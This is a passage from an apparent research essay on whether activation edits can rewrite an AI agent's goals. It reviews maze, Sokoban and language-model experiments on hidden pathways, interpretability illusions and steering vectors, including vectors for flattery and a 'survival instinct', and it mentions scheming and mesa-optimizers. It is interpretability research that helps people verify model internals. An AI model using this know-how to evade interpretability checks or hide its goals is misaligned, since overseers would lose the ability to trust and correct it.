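*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an edit that looks more like a change of goal. The agent plays Heist, a maze game in which it has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The test used a cross-shaped maze with one of the four objects in each arm and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. The unedited agent still went for the blue key 93% of the time. When the experimenter added 4.8 to every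 activation in one layer, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time.

The edit applies the same number to every position in the layer, so it doesn't mark any spot as the place to go. It is therefore a better candidate for a change in g than the edit to channel 55. The agent also kept its ability to navigate. The network's first layer has separate channels that detect particular objects, but in the edited layer, the same channels respond to all of those objects at different levels. A realist could interpret the overall level as the setting that selects the target.

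But a belief could be responsible here too. In this network, activations in the relevant layers rise as the agent collects objects, so adding a constant to them makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. The agent may still be following its usual order but be wrong about how far it has got. The thesis notes this resemblance. It also warns that the edit pushes activations into unusual states and so may work through a hidden pathway, one that ordinary inputs don't activate.

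The intervention is also hard to use. In that layer, the best result for the red key was 52%, which required subtracting 5.8. In an earlier layer, the best result was 75%, which came from adding 0.3. The experimenter had to find these values by trial and error because nobody could predict which value would select which object. A reductionist would expect something like this from a network that has learned an order for collecting objects and has no general place to write a target.

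The thesis also includes an edit that clearly concerns places. When the experimenter set the activations for part of the maze to zero, the agent avoided that part whichever object was there. Doing this to three arms of the original cross maze sent the agent to the fourth every time. Someone who saw only the agent walking to the green key could not tell which of the two edits had been made.

### A new route to the same goal

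In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one sits on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that had learned the game by trial and error plans ahead.

They first trained probes to read two kinds of information about each square: from which direction, if any, the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction, if any, it will next push a box off it. Each probe learns a vector for every possible answer, including "never". The researchers then used these vectors to write to the network, by adding the vector for answer k to the activations at square (x, y):

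$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set the routes were for the agent, and in the other they were for a box. They added "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction to the first square of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions each, so they were less varied than the number suggests. In the network's final layer, the edit succeeded in 98.8% of the levels with two routes for the agent and 80.6% of those with two routes for a box. Vectors of similar size from untrained, random probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. The 27.8% is an average over five random probes with a standard deviation of 38 points, so some must have worked quite often.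 That may be because any disturbance that steers the agent away from the short route leaves only the long one. The box levels are a more demanding test, and random vectors almost never worked there.

These edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal. The agent still put every box on a target, and an edit counted as a success only if the agent did so. Bush and colleagues would therefore have recorded a failure if an edit had replaced the goal, for example by making the agent push boxes into corners.

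The result does support the other half of the realist's picture, the goal-achieving engine. The direction vector marked only the first square of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. When Bush and colleagues read the agent's plan with their probes after an edit, they found that the plan itself had changed, which suggests that the edit did more than force a single move. Something in the network can take part of a plan and complete it competently. Whether it would do the same for a different goal is a separate matter, and Sokoban is a poor place to find out. *Searching for Goals*, which discusses this agent, calls retargeting infeasible in that environment, presumably because the game offers only one kind of thing to achieve. (Its own experiments in a richer game, Craftax, found what it calls "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no long-range planning that the researchers could redirect.)

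In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a Sokoban network with the same architecture and found how it builds its plans. Some channels hold the planned moves, and others hold mainly the locations of targets. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets, extends them a few squares at a time, and cuts back the ones that hit a wall. The strongest route then suppresses the alternatives. After the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones.

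They conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. This realist reading has considerable support, because the network compares possible routes before it acts and favours those that connect boxes to targets.

The reductionist can point to the network's preference for short routes. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports that training gave the network 10 points for solving a level and took away 0.1 for every step, so saving steps earned a higher score. But the channels that hold the plan don't record how long a route is. Shorter routes usually win because they join up first, and the researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. "It wants to save steps" is a good summary of what the network does, but it doesn't correspond to any representation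 of route length in these channels. Reductionists think all talk of goals works this way. Their view seems true of this preference and less true of the preference for getting boxes onto targets, since the network does represent the targets and builds its routes from them.

That also suggests a way to try replacing the goal. The weights that start a route respond to the appearance of a target, so an experimenter could rewrite them to respond to another kind of tile. If the network then solved new levels by pushing boxes onto those tiles, while its target channels still marked the real targets, it would be hard to call this a false belief about where the targets were.

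### How much a success can support

A successful edit can support several claims of very different strength. The table below lists them from weakest to strongest. Evidence for a claim near the top may provide little support for those further down.

| Claim | What the edit has to achieve | Nearest result above |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses this representation | It changes behaviour more than a similar edit elsewhere does | Patching the cheese channels (Mini and colleagues) |
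| The representation has a particular content | Behaviour changes to fit the new content | Writing a location into channel 55 |
| The rest of the network can work with new content | The network completes, over many steps, what the edit only began | The long routes in Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) |
| One part selects among goals the network already has | The network pursues another familiar goal, and follows its object if it moves | The switch from blue key to green key, if it wasn't a false belief about progress |
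| There is a goal slot that accepts new goals of one kind | The network competently pursues goals of that kind that it never had in training | Channel 55, if "be at this square" counts as a goal |
| There is a general goal slot | The same part accepts goals of many different kinds | None |

The fifth row depends on how finely we describe goals. If the mouse's goal is to be at a certain square, then channel 55 can be called a slot for squares, though it works badly far from the mouse's usual route. If the goal is to get cheese, then it never changed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that this problem is general. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese could be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that would stop it being hungry, and we could always add more detail to the description. The paper concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

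That conclusion may be too strong for comparing edits, because an experimenter can test some of these descriptions against each other. After an edit, they can move the object, replace it with a similar one, or put two of them in the maze, and see which description still predicts where the mouse goes. "This square" and "the green key, wherever it is" are very different descriptions, and one more run with the key in a new place would help a lot in deciding between them. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

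A higher success rate doesn't make a result better evidence about goals. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how often they could change their network's next move. Editing the channels that hold the planned box movements worked 86.3% of the time, and editing the channels that pass on the next action, just before the output, worked 99.7% of the time. The second edit is more reliable because it leaves less for the network to do, and for the same reason it reveals less about goals. The maze edit was much less reliable, but the network still had to find its own way to the target, in mazes with different walls.

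The counting argument about scheming depends on a wide range of goals, and only the last row would provide that range. To support that row, researchers would have to write unrelated kinds of goals, including some that training never rewarded, into the same part of one network and find that the network pursued each with its usual skill.

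## Can a retargeting succeed through a mechanism the network does not normally use?

A retargeting can succeed this way, at least in networks that researchers have built or altered to make it happen. An edit can push a network's activations into a state that ordinary inputs never produce, activating a hidden pathway that redirects the network. This may have happened with the agent that switched keys. If the delivery robot reached the loading bay through a hidden pathway, we still wouldn't know how it normally chooses its destination.

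### How an edit leaves the natural region

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple geometric example. Imagine a layer with only two activations, in which ordinary inputs produce points inside a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). An experimenter runs the network on the second input but replaces the first activation with its value from the first input. The result is (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

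$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

Ordinary inputs produce each of these two values, but never both at once, so the new point lies outside the circle. Similarly, if you swapped the heights of a toddler and a basketball player, each height and weight would still be ordinary, but nobody has those combinations.

Grant and colleagues prove that the circle is typical. If the natural activations fill a convex region (one without dents or holes), swapping coordinates is certain to stay inside it only if the region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Correlated activations don't fill such a box. They also tested three common editing methods on language models, and all three moved activations further from the natural ones than natural variation would explain. One was distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap between runs and is the kind of method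 used in the Alpaca study.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Leaving the natural region doesn't always matter. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

$$W(h+v) = Wh$$

and the edit has no effect on anything downstream. Similarly, if the network uses only the sign of some variable, an edit can give that variable an unusual size without changing what the network does.

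A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or sets up a change in behaviour that appears only in other situations. Grant and colleagues illustrate the first case with a tiny network that has four inputs and three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive, and the network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

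which is zero for every natural state in the example. The experimenter now takes the average difference between A states and B states, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to the natural B state (0, 0, 1, 0).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
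| Edited B state | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network now outputs "A", as the experimenter hoped, but the edited state produces this output entirely through the third unit, whereas natural A states produce it through the first or second. If the experimenter moves the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the third unit becomes inactive and the output is no longer "A", so an experimenter who allowed only natural activations would have recorded a failure.

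Grant and colleagues call the second kind of harm a dormant behavioural change. They add a third answer, "C", to the network, along with a signal representing context. The edited network answers "A" when the signal is below 0.75 and "C" when it is higher, whereas an unedited network would not answer "C" at any signal below 1. Similarly, an edited robot could pass every test in one building and then go somewhere unexpected in another.

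An engineer who only wants the robot to go to the loading bay may not care which pathway in the network gets it there, as long as no dormant change appears later. But goal realists make a claim about the network's own machinery, and success through a hidden pathway supports that claim much less.

### The dispute over the "interpretability illusion"

Researchers had been arguing about a special case of this problem since 2023, when Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can work by combining two directions, neither of which would change the output if swapped alone. Their simplest network takes a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is x. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.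 The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

Suppose an experimenter runs this network on 1 and replaces the value along the diagonal direction between the first two units with the value from a run on 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would have given the same output, but the third unit hasn't changed. The swap works because the first unit differs between the two runs, and swapping along the diagonal turns that difference into activity in the second unit.

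Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to". The model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had found that some attention heads, which move information between words, record in the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this record to pick the other name. An MLP layer, which is a block of neurons, sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

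Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in that MLP layer that appeared to hold the name's position. Swapping it removed 46.7% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. When Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Swapping all the layer's activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name. By contrast, swapping a direction in the residual stream reversed the gap (140.7%), and most of that effect remained (127.5%) after a comparable removal.

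Makelov and colleagues argued that such illusions should be common, because they expect a suitable direction in nearly any MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network. They found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The same problem affects edits to weights. They showed that a popular method for rewriting facts in a model's weights can work through a dormant pathway, which would explain why earlier researchers could use it to change a fact by editing layers that didn't seem to store it.

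Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion". They first objected that the test for an illusion also classifies good explanations as illusions. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. But if you remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, as the test requires, you lose 80% of the effect, and the output in the example above is 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues concluded that these directions are part of how networks represent things, and that a good method should be able to find them.

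Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from real models was weak. The direction that removed 46.7% of the gap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. They read this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended the result in advance, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three that each closed half the gap would together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticized a second experiment, on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it might not have worked on any others.

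Wu and colleagues seem right that a swap that almost never changes the answer is a poor example of a misleading success. But the result with random weights is hard to dismiss. If an edit works about as well in a layer that has learned nothing, its success in a trained layer can't show what that layer has learned. Neither side could settle how often real successes use the wrong mechanism, because nobody knew for certain which mechanism any given success had used.

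### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding their own hidden pathways to real language models. They used GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran 1,405,500 edits across 928 configurations. In one task, the model chose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and in the other it chose "is" or "are" to agree with a noun.

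Each configuration with planted pathways had 24 extra units. A unit measures the activations in a later layer along one direction and fires only above a threshold:

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

Here x is the input to that layer, u is the direction, and the threshold b is set slightly above the highest value that any test prompt produces. The units are therefore inactive on every ordinary prompt and don't change the model's answers. An edit can push the activations past the threshold, and half of the units then tend to push the model's answer in a direction that could make the edit look successful, though the sign was random for some of these. Liu and Chen could rerun any edit with the planted units switched off. If the edit had produced the intended answer but the answer then flipped back, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

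The experiment used four kinds of pathway. The first used new units that affected the output directly, the second drove a single existing neuron, and the third spread its effect over 64 existing neurons. All three can be detected because individual units do things they never do on ordinary prompts. The fourth spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual.

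Liu and Chen found that the distance between edited and natural activations was not a reliable way to detect wrong-mechanism successes. They scored this and other measures by how often each ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so a perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below chance for every model and every kind of pathway. On the other task, it never scored above 0.62.

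A score below chance means the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. So an experimenter can't defend a retargeting just by showing that the edited activations look natural.

### Searching for an edit that works

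Distributed alignment search adjusts its directions until the swap gives the desired answer, which makes it good at finding hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, with the three visible kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes across all four models were pathway-dominated, meaning that the planted units supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers.

The results depended heavily on the alternative. On the noun task, where GPT-2 has a strong signal of its own, the pathways dominated only 0.2–7% of the search's successes in that model. The share was higher in the larger models, reaching 47–76% in Qwen. The search also made much less use of the pathways that kept each neuron within its natural range, which dominated about 6–25% of its successes on the pronoun task.

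Liu and Chen then barred the search from using the 32 directions in which the activations varied most, as well as the direction that had worked in the unaltered model. In GPT-2, the restricted search still changed the pronoun in 12–26% of cases with visible pathways present, and all of those successes were pathway-dominated.

Penalizing unusual activity in later layers helped the unrestricted search. In GPT-2, the penalty cut the pathway-dominated share of successes on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help the restricted search, which succeeded less often, and 92–100% of its remaining successes were still pathway-dominated.

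### Testing what happens after the edit

Since distance at the site of the edit doesn't work, Liu and Chen look further along the network. They first record the range of each later neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the edit while clamping those neurons to their recorded ranges, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears:

$$\text{hidden-pathway contribution} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{margin} - \text{margin after clamping})}{\text{typical margin on ordinary prompts}}$$

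Suppose an edit makes the model prefer "she" by a margin of 4, clamping reduces the margin to 1, and the typical margin is 3. Unusual activity then supplied 3 of the 4, which is as much support for "she" as the model normally has in total, so the contribution is 3/3 = 1.

For the three visible kinds of pathway, this test scored 0.82–1.00 at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, much better than distance did. But the conditions favoured the test. Clamping a new unit that is always inactive on ordinary prompts switches it off, which is nearly what Liu and Chen did to label the successes.

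The fourth kind of pathway is harder to detect because its neurons stay within their natural ranges, so clamping them to those ranges has no effect. On these pathways the test scored only 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. Liu and Chen tried moving each layer's activity to the nearest natural pattern before testing, which makes unusual combinations visible. This raised the scores to 0.73–0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen on the noun task, but scores on the pronoun task remained close to chance in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

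The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last word of the prompt, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other words. It can also detect a pathway that isn't there, because later parts of a network sometimes behave differently in response to clamping.

### How often does this happen without planted pathways?

Liu and Chen also applied the test to models they hadn't altered. For ordinary edits, including unrestricted distributed alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes had a contribution above 1 in any model and task. In the larger Pythia model, they also ran the restricted search, excluding only the direction of greatest variation and the one that already worked. This search changed the answer in 24–33% of cases on average, but none of its 2,232 successes had a contribution above 1, probably because it had found more of the model's genuine signal.

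Qwen was the exception. On the noun task, about 30% of the restricted search's successes had a contribution above 1 (49 of 154 when it excluded one main direction, 47 of 155 when it excluded four). All of these came from edits at the last word, which drove some neurons outside the range they show on ordinary prompts, where they are also active. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates, because no one knows the true mechanism in an unaltered model.

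These low rates are good evidence against pathways that are visible in individual neurons, because the same threshold flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when pathways of that kind were planted in models. But it flagged at most 2.6% when the planted pathway kept every neuron in its natural range. If nearly a third of the successes in an unaltered model relied on pathways like that, the threshold would flag only about 0.8% of all successes.

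### A flexible enough map can fit any algorithm

Even without a hidden pathway, an experimenter can also create a false success by using too powerful a method to translate between the network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, a fairly simple map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

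They proved that, under certain assumptions, some such map will make any network appear to implement any algorithm for the task it performs. The most important assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that, for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it. The first lets the map recognise the exact input, and the second ensures that it can always write an activation that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With no limit on its complexity, the map can work like an enormous lookup table.

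Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on the task of picking the right name. The maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Simpler, linear maps came close to perfect only in a fully trained model. The flexible maps also did badly when the test sentences used names absent from training, so they had not found a general variable for the network to use.

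The same could happen with a goal slot. Suppose an engineer trains a complicated program to turn the words "loading bay" into activations for the robot's network, and the robot then goes to the bay. The program may have learned which activations trigger each turn, in which case the knowledge of how to get there would be in the program. A better test would use a simple mapping from words to activations and try it on destinations that weren't used to fit it.

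### The effect on the false-positive rate

These experiments changed a single answer, such as a pronoun, a verb or a name, rather than a goal. A successful retargeting has to produce competent behaviour over many steps, which should make false positives rarer than in these experiments. Some could still occur, because a hidden pathway could feed a false location to the robot's normal route planner, which would then plan a competent route there.

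The 81–100% figure describes successes in models where Liu and Chen had planted a convenient pathway, so it isn't the probability that a network without a goal slot would pass a test for one. The restricted search comes closer to measuring that probability, because it can't use the main genuine signal. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, it succeeded in 1.3% of cases without planted pathways and in 12–26% with visible planted pathways. A goal-slot test could have a low false-positive rate in one network and a much higher rate in another, depending on which pathways each network contains.

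An experimenter can also be right that a slot exists but wrong about where it is. In GPT-2, the misleading MLP direction worked by changing the record of name position that later heads normally use. The network did have such a record, but the MLP layer didn't hold it. If a hidden pathway goes straight to the output, the experimenter could be wrong about both the slot's existence and its location.

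Hidden pathways weaken the evidence from a success much more than the evidence from a failure. The earlier test finds 30% of slots and has a 5% false-positive rate, which gives a success a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose a hidden pathway would also turn 10% of the failures into successes, whether or not there is a slot. The false-positive rate rises to 14.5%, and the ratio for a success falls to about 2.6. The ratio for a failure stays at 0.74, because the pathway removes the same share of failures in both cases.

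Checking for hidden pathways is harder for a goal than for a pronoun. Liu and Chen's test compares an edited run with ordinary runs that lead to the same answer, but a robot that has only sought its dock has no ordinary runs in which it seeks the loading bay. If it adopted the new goal, its later layers might need combinations of activity they had never produced, and clamping those layers to their usual ranges could make a genuine retargeting look false. The comparison is more practical for goals the network already has. With the key-collecting agent, an experimenter could record the range of activity in the later layers while the unedited agent heads for the green key, then hold the edited agent's layers to that range and see whether it still heads for the green key.

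## How can a rewritten goal be told from a push on the output?

An experimenter can tell a rewritten goal from a push on the output by leaving the edit in place and changing the situation. Suppose an edit makes the delivery robot turn left, towards the loading bay. If the edit only makes left turns more likely, the robot will keep turning left even when the bay is on its right. If the robot has a new goal, it should turn whichever way leads to the bay. Researchers have run a similar test on language models, although they rewrote the record of a state rather than a goal.

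### An edited state and the next move

In the state-tracking task from *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, a model reads a list of moves and writes the state after each one. Every state has a visible part, with four possible values, and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, but the hidden bit also depends on their order. One version of the task uses quaternion multiplication, in which i × j = k but j × i = −k. The visible part of both products is k, and the sign is the hidden bit. The other uses the rotations and reflections of a square.

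The model writes the hidden bit as a letter. The researchers left the letter unchanged and edited the activations at its position in layer 12. They changed only a small set of 16 directions, which they call a register, so that it matched the opposite bit. If the true state is s, the edited state is s̃ and the next move is m, a true rewrite should make the model apply m to s̃. The score is therefore

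$$R = P(\text{next hidden bit} = \text{hidden bit of } m(\tilde{s}))$$

The model scored the 80% given earlier with the quaternion rules and the 91% with the square. Control edits of the same kind, in random directions or directions outside the register, scored about 2%, meaning the model almost always continued from the true state.

Two controls tested whether the edit had supplied a state rather than an answer. In the move-swap control, the researchers kept the edited state and compared moves that should lead from it to opposite hidden bits. The model's answers matched the move it was given more often than they matched the other move, by 57 percentage points for the quaternions and 68 for the square. If the edit had only pushed the output towards one fixed letter, the difference would have been zero.

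In the conflicting-continuation control, the researchers copied activations from real runs that had reached the state s̃ but whose next hidden bit differed from the one the current move required. If the copied activations had already contained that run's next bit as the answer, the model should have repeated it. Instead, it followed the current move in 80% of quaternion cases and 90% of square cases.

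The task can't rule out that the edit somehow inverted the model's next answer. Under both sets of rules, flipping the current hidden bit flips the next one whatever the move is, so such an edit would pass both controls. A hidden variable with more than two values would make that explanation much less plausible.

The results also depended on how the model was trained. The main model was a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained to write out every intermediate state. The original model and a copy trained only to give final answers scored at chance when the researchers edited the same place. A probe could read the hidden bit perfectly there in all three models, because the letter itself was there, but only the main model used it as a state to compute from. A version of Mistral-7B that was also trained to write out the states scored 93% and 94%.

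A small register can still affect the answer through many routes. In the quaternion version, blocking one attention connection removed about 94% of the edit's effect, but in the version with the square, no single connection accounted for more than about a quarter of the effect. A goal slot could likewise be compact even if the machinery that reads it is spread out.

### Function vectors

The same researchers compared the register edit with function vectors, a common form of additive steering. A function vector is meant to make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish. To build one, experimenters give the model correct examples ("dog → perro"), find the attention heads that most help it answer correctly, and average those heads' outputs over many prompts. They then add the average, usually scaled, while the model reads a prompt with scrambled examples ("dog → gato").

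In the quaternion task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the register edit. The two edits had similar effects on the answer but made mostly different changes to the activations, since only about 6–13% of the function vector's squared length lay within the register. However, later layers may have converted the function vector into a change in the register.

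The researchers then asked whether function vectors recreate the activation a model naturally has when it performs a task. If they do, copying in the natural activation should work too, and the vector should still work when scaled to the size of the natural change. They tested one task in each of two models, with 64 new prompts per model. As a reference, they copied the final word's activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer, which produced the right answer every time. They scored the other edits by

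$$E = \frac{\text{average gain in preference for the right answer under the edit}}{\text{average gain under the reference}}$$

| Edit | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its effective size | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural activation copied at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's size | 61% | −10% |
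| Average natural change, enlarged | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for a different task, same size | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same size | 18% | −32% |

The function vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. At the natural size they had almost no effect, and the model's own activation from a correct prompt had almost none either. So the vectors weren't restoring the model's normal activation at that layer.

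The researchers limit their conclusion because they tested one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. The one-layer patch also changed only the final word's activation, so the model could still represent the task at other words, in other layers or across several places at once. The reference doesn't locate a task state either. Its success was close to guaranteed, since it includes the last layer, which the model uses to produce its answer.

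Two further tests make it less likely that these vectors set a lasting task. In the first, the researchers added a vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. If the vector had already set a lasting task, the task-specific effect should have survived, but in all 14 cases it disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. In the second, they used two arbitrary labels for the answers and swapped which label was correct. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. If the vector had meant "give the correct answer", the effect of steering should have switched with the labels, but it did not.

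But a function vector does more than push a model towards particular words. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 tasks in six models. Each vector was the difference between a model's average activations with and without worked examples. The vectors worked best in layers 2–8, whereas the right answer became readable only in layers 28–32. When Nadaf translated the vectors into words using the models' own output layers, the results were incoherent, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy.

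An edit can therefore control later computation without writing the answer or rewriting a variable that the network normally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* treats this as a separate category, "downstream control". As evidence about goals, it has the same weakness as a push on the output, because the network's behavior changes but the experimenter hasn't shown that the network is using the edited value as a goal.

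### Does the direction of the edit matter?

A very large vector might change behaviour just because it is large. The last four rows of the table test this with other directions scaled to the same size as the function vector. In Llama, none of them did much to promote the right answer. In Qwen, three of them worked about as well as the function vector, including the one made for a different task, so calling the original a "past-tense vector" would be misleading. This may not be a general difference between Qwen and Llama, because the task, the layer and the size of the vector differed too.

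Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found more consistent evidence that direction matters. The study tested contrastive steering on four models and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and a "survival instinct". This method builds a vector from the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. On new multiple-choice questions, the vectors moved the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction.

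Raj compared these vectors with three kinds of control. The first used random directions of the same size. The second used random directions that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the vectors did. The third repeated the original construction but randomly swapped which answer in each pair counted as showing the behaviour. Each control had an average effect close to zero.

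Those averages are weaker evidence than they look, because random swapping is as likely to produce a vector that points towards the behaviour as one that points away from it, and the two largely cancel in an average. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured the cosine between each randomised vector and the original in Qwen3-14B. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. A quarter of the randomised vectors had a cosine above 0.5, and 4 of the 320 had a larger effect than the original.

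Purely random directions have a different limitation, which is that they don't test directions similar to the steering vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are close to perpendicular to it. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, random directions had 26.5% of the original vector's effect on average, while directions with a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3 had 73%. A vector can therefore outperform every random direction and still be one of many that work. Raj also warns that a specific effect doesn't make a vector the model's unique representation of a behaviour.

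*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. For small edits, a matrix J approximates how a change in activations changes the output. If Jv₀ = 0, then v₀ is one of the harmless directions described earlier. An experimenter can add any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector v without changing v's effect on the output, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Behaviour alone can't show which of them, if any, the network uses to represent the trait.

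Their experiments are less conclusive than the algebra. Across two models and five traits, such as formality and sentiment, adding a random perpendicular direction made little difference to how strongly the text showed the trait. But these directions clearly did affect the output. In Qwen, for example, adding a perpendicular vector of equal size to the formality vector moved the model's raw output scores almost as far as the formality vector had (40.9 compared with 43.7). Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly verify which directions have no effect.

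The algebra also suggests how to narrow the possibilities. J depends on the input x, so two vectors v and v′ are interchangeable across a set of situations only if

$$J(x)\,(v-v') = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the set}$$

Each new kind of situation can rule out more vectors. If two vectors had the same effect in every possible situation, the difference between them would be irrelevant to whether the network has a goal slot.

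### Changing the circumstances after the edit

Luo and colleagues show how much a second situation can reveal. They tested steering vectors that were meant to make models stick to the facts instead of agreeing with the user. When the user was wrong, the vectors improved the score in two models, under both of two scoring methods. When the user was right, the score fell in three of those four cases. This pattern suggests that the vectors were often making the models oppose the user. An experimenter who had tested only mistaken users could not have told the difference. (In free-form answers rated by people, one of the two models did correct mistaken users more often without doing noticeably worse with correct ones.)

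In the register test, the experimenter knew the rule for the next state. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, extend the idea to cases where the experimenter doesn't know how the model represents the state. They record the model's activations before choosing what to ask next. They then compare two internal states by the model's responses to many possible requests, such as comparing, inverting or updating something, because states that produce the same answer now can produce different answers later. An experimenter testing a goal edit should also finalize the edit before choosing the new situations, so that nobody can tune the edit to pass them.

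Abel and Ho (2026) suggest in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is that goals combine with new knowledge about the world to guide action flexibly. Psychologists use this to distinguish goals from habits in animals. For example, if they move the water in a maze and a rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that the rat represents a goal.

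The delivery robot can show how this would work for retargeting. The example extends the published register test from states to goals. Suppose the robot starts at a junction with its dock straight ahead. The loading bay is a short way down the left corridor, and the right corridor leads to the bay by a longer route. After the edit, the robot turns left and reaches the bay. The engineer now leaves the edit exactly as it is and changes the building:

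| Change | If the robot's new goal is the loading bay | If the edit only favours left turns |
|---|---|---|
| Crates block the left corridor | It turns right and takes the longer route | It turns left and gets stuck |
| A locked door closes off the bay, and a key card hangs near the dock | It fetches the card, opens the door and goes to the bay | It turns left and stops at the door |
| The bay moves to the end of the right corridor | It turns right | It turns left |

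Changing the building serves the same purpose as changing the next move in the register test, because the right action varies while the edit stays the same. The dock is straight ahead so that the robot's old goal would not produce the same turns. The engineer should balance the trials so that always turning left succeeds only half the time. Moving the bay also helps tell a new goal from a false belief, as in the maze with the cheese and the key.

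The key card needs a comparison of its own, since an edit might simply attract the robot to cards. The engineer should measure

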